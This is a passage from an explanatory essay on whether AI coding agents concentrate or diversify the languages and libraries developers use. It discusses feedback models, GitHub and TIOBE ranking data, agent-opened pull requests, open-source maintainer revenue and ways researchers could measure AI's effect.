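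A related formula works with shares instead of individual choices. If a tool has a share *s* of existing projects and its only rival has the rest, its share of new projects is

p = s^a / (s^a + (1 − s)^a)

The exponent *a* measures how strongly existing popularity attracts new projects. The table shows what happens in the long run to a tool that starts with a 60% share, based on results in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*.

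| *a* | Share of new projects | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | The two tools end up equal |
| 1 | 60% | The shares settle at a level that depends on early chance |
| 1.5 | 65% | One tool takes nearly everything |
| 2 | 69% | One tool takes nearly everything, sooner |

The leading tool's share can take a while to reach its long-run level. When *a* is 1.5, its share of all projects rises from 60% to about 64% after the number of projects doubles, and to about 74% after three doublings.

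The formula also suggests how to measure *a*, because it is equivalent to

log(p/(1 − p)) = *a* × log(s/(1 − s))

A researcher could plot the left side against the right for many pairs of tools, and *a* would be the slope. But the slope would reflect everything that makes popular tools attractive, including tutorials, hiring and compatibility. To separate out AI's effect, the researcher would need to estimate *a* separately for projects started with and without AI. Both estimates would also need to account for quality, since a better tool gains users whatever its current share.

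No published study appears to have done this. Developers who still work without AI may be unusual in other ways, and public records seldom show who chose a library. Counting what a model picks in an empty folder is not enough either, because users can reject the choice or specify another. AI might even reduce *a* if it makes unfamiliar tools nearly as easy to use as familiar ones.

### Language rankings in 2025 and 2026

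TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, with 2.636 million monthly contributors after growing 66% in a year. This is weak evidence for the feedback argument, because TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript, and a loop that only favoured the most popular language would have kept one of them in front. InfoQ also acknowledges that frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, so part of the growth has a cause other than the feedback loop.

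Language use on GitHub is concentrated. The It's FOSS article *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that nearly 80% of new repositories in 2025 used just six languages. But a figure for one year doesn't show whether the concentration is increasing.

In October 2026, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that the ten languages most used by its more than 30,000 respondents were mostly the same as before, while Rust had risen to 12th. Some less common languages are also rising in the TIOBE Index, which ranks languages by measures such as the number of courses and skilled engineers. Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) reported that in October Julia rose from 21st to 18th, Dart from 41st to 27th and OCaml from 38th to 26th. Python stayed first, although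 its rating had fallen below 19% in June, according to Ticong's *TIOBE Index June 2026* (2026).

TIOBE's chief executive, Paul Jansen, gives reasons that have little to do with coding agents, such as OCaml's use in trading systems and the success of Flutter, a Dart framework for building apps. The index also added Mandarin search terms in October, which may have moved some languages. A month later, Go replaced Rust in the top ten, according to *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026). These rankings don't show a simple narrowing, but they are too unstable to rule out a gradual effect.

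Actual code would be better evidence, but a change in the public data makes it harder to compare language use over time. In October 2025, GitHub removed language information from its public activity feed. *GitHub Language Trends*, by guenhter, therefore uses one main language per repository for earlier figures and a breakdown of several for later ones. The project also filters out bots and very active accounts, which may remove some of the agents whose influence researchers want to study.

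### Agent-written code and the concentration of packages

Agents now produce enough code to affect what later models learn. In September 2026, agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The figure counts pull requests rather than lines of code, classifies them by who wrote the first draft, and doesn't show which libraries the agents used. Twist and Zhang found that agents use a wide range of libraries in existing projects.

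The last link is harder to check, because AI developers seldom reveal how they choose training data. They can filter out AI-written code, add examples of rare languages or train on tasks they build themselves. Further exposure may also have less effect. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a model on text about one service, most of the change in its choices came in the first third of the training.

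Attention to software projects was already very uneven. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, report that only 10.3 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star. To find out whether use is becoming more concentrated, a researcher could track the effective number of options:

effective number = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²

The effective number of libraries is 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is each library's share of downloads. Two equally popular libraries have an effective number of 2. In PyPI Stats' October 2026 figures, counting only requests and httpx, requests has 66% of downloads and httpx has 34%, so the effective number is 1.8. If requests reached 90%, it would fall to 1.2. A researcher would need monthly figures for many kinds of library, and would have to allow for automated downloads, which can rise without any developer making a new choice.

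### The prospects of new frameworks

If the feedback argument is right, new frameworks should struggle most because they have little public code. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the libraries that models recommended had a median age of more than seven years. But newer agents don't always choose the older tool. In Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Code chose Vitest far more often than the older Jest. The evidence lacks a comparison of how quickly frameworks gained users before and after agents became common.

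Koren and colleagues describe another way AI could reduce choice, which doesn't depend on familiarity. Many maintainers earn money or recognition when people read their documentation, report bugs or ask questions. If an agent does the reading, the maintainer gets less in return, even if more people use the software. Their main example is Tailwind, a popular framework for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator said traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

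In the team's economic model, this leads fewer developers to release open-source software, so users have fewer packages to choose from. But if only professional developers use AI to build software, and everyone else still deals directly with the projects they rely on, the model predicts more packages of higher quality. Tailwind also shows that a project popular with agents may still be unable to pay its maintainers.

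### Separating AI from earlier trends

Popular languages and libraries were gaining users long before coding agents, so a rise in concentration since 2023 would not by itself show that AI was the cause. A researcher could instead compare places where developers adopted AI at different rates. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by US contributors in December 2024, compared with 11.7% in China.

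Suppose a popular library's share rose from 60% to 70% in a country with heavy AI use and from 60% to 66% in one with light use. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, 4 percentage points. This assumes that the library's share would otherwise have followed the same trend in both countries, which the researcher can check against the years before AI assistants. The researcher can also check whether the effect is larger for tools that models handle much better than rival tools, as it should be if the feedback argument is right.

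### How AI could widen choice

The best evidence that AI widens choice comes from the same study by Daniotti and colleagues. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in 80 million code contributions and compared each developer's work at different levels of AI use. At the average US level of AI use, developers used 2.2% more libraries that were new to their work and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. The researchers caution that their method was not designed to establish cause. A developer who starts a new kind of project may turn to AI and to new libraries at the same time. The data end in 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

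Each developer can use a wider range of libraries while the group as a whole uses a narrower one. If four developers each use a different web library and AI leads them all to use the same two, each developer goes from one library to two, but the group goes from four to two. Daniotti and colleagues also found more combinations of libraries that no one in their data had used before, which is better evidence of variety across the group. But a few new combinations can appear even while most projects converge on the same tools.

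Agents can also learn an unfamiliar tool from its documentation. Ashik and colleagues found that full documentation nearly doubled models' success with recently changed functions. If reading a few pages let an agent use httpx as well as requests, the first step in the argument would barely apply to established libraries. It would still apply to some other tools, since models with full documentation failed many tasks with private libraries. Developers also may not use this ability much. In the Stack Overflow survey, 67% of respondents said that when they develop with AI, they mainly use it to generate code in areas they already know.

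Easier migration would weaken lock-in, because Arthur's model assumes that people keep what they first chose. If an agent can move a project from requests to httpx in an afternoon, an early choice matters less. But the agent can move a project in the other direction just as easily, so whether migration adds variety depends on who decides to migrate and why. Migration can also be slow. Ghimire and Damian found one project removing a component library, and more than half of the old imports were still there at the end of the study.

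When an agent writes its own code instead of adding a library, as Claude Code sometimes did in Ong and Vikati's test, the most popular library also becomes less dominant. The code becomes more varied, but developers don't necessarily get a wider choice of maintained tools, because each project now has its own version that nobody else tests or repairs. Small libraries could also lose users this way, and they have fewer users to begin with.

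Some narrowing would be useful. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable to one line as more connecting lines adopt it. Similarly, when software projects share a library, programmers can move between projects more easily, and one security fix helps every project. A smaller range of tools does harm when it keeps out a better one, or when many projects share the same fault. As an example of a shared fault, Wang and colleagues found that version 2.31.0 of requests, which has known security flaws, was among the vulnerable versions that at least nine of their ten models specified most often. A user who switched models would probably have received the same version.
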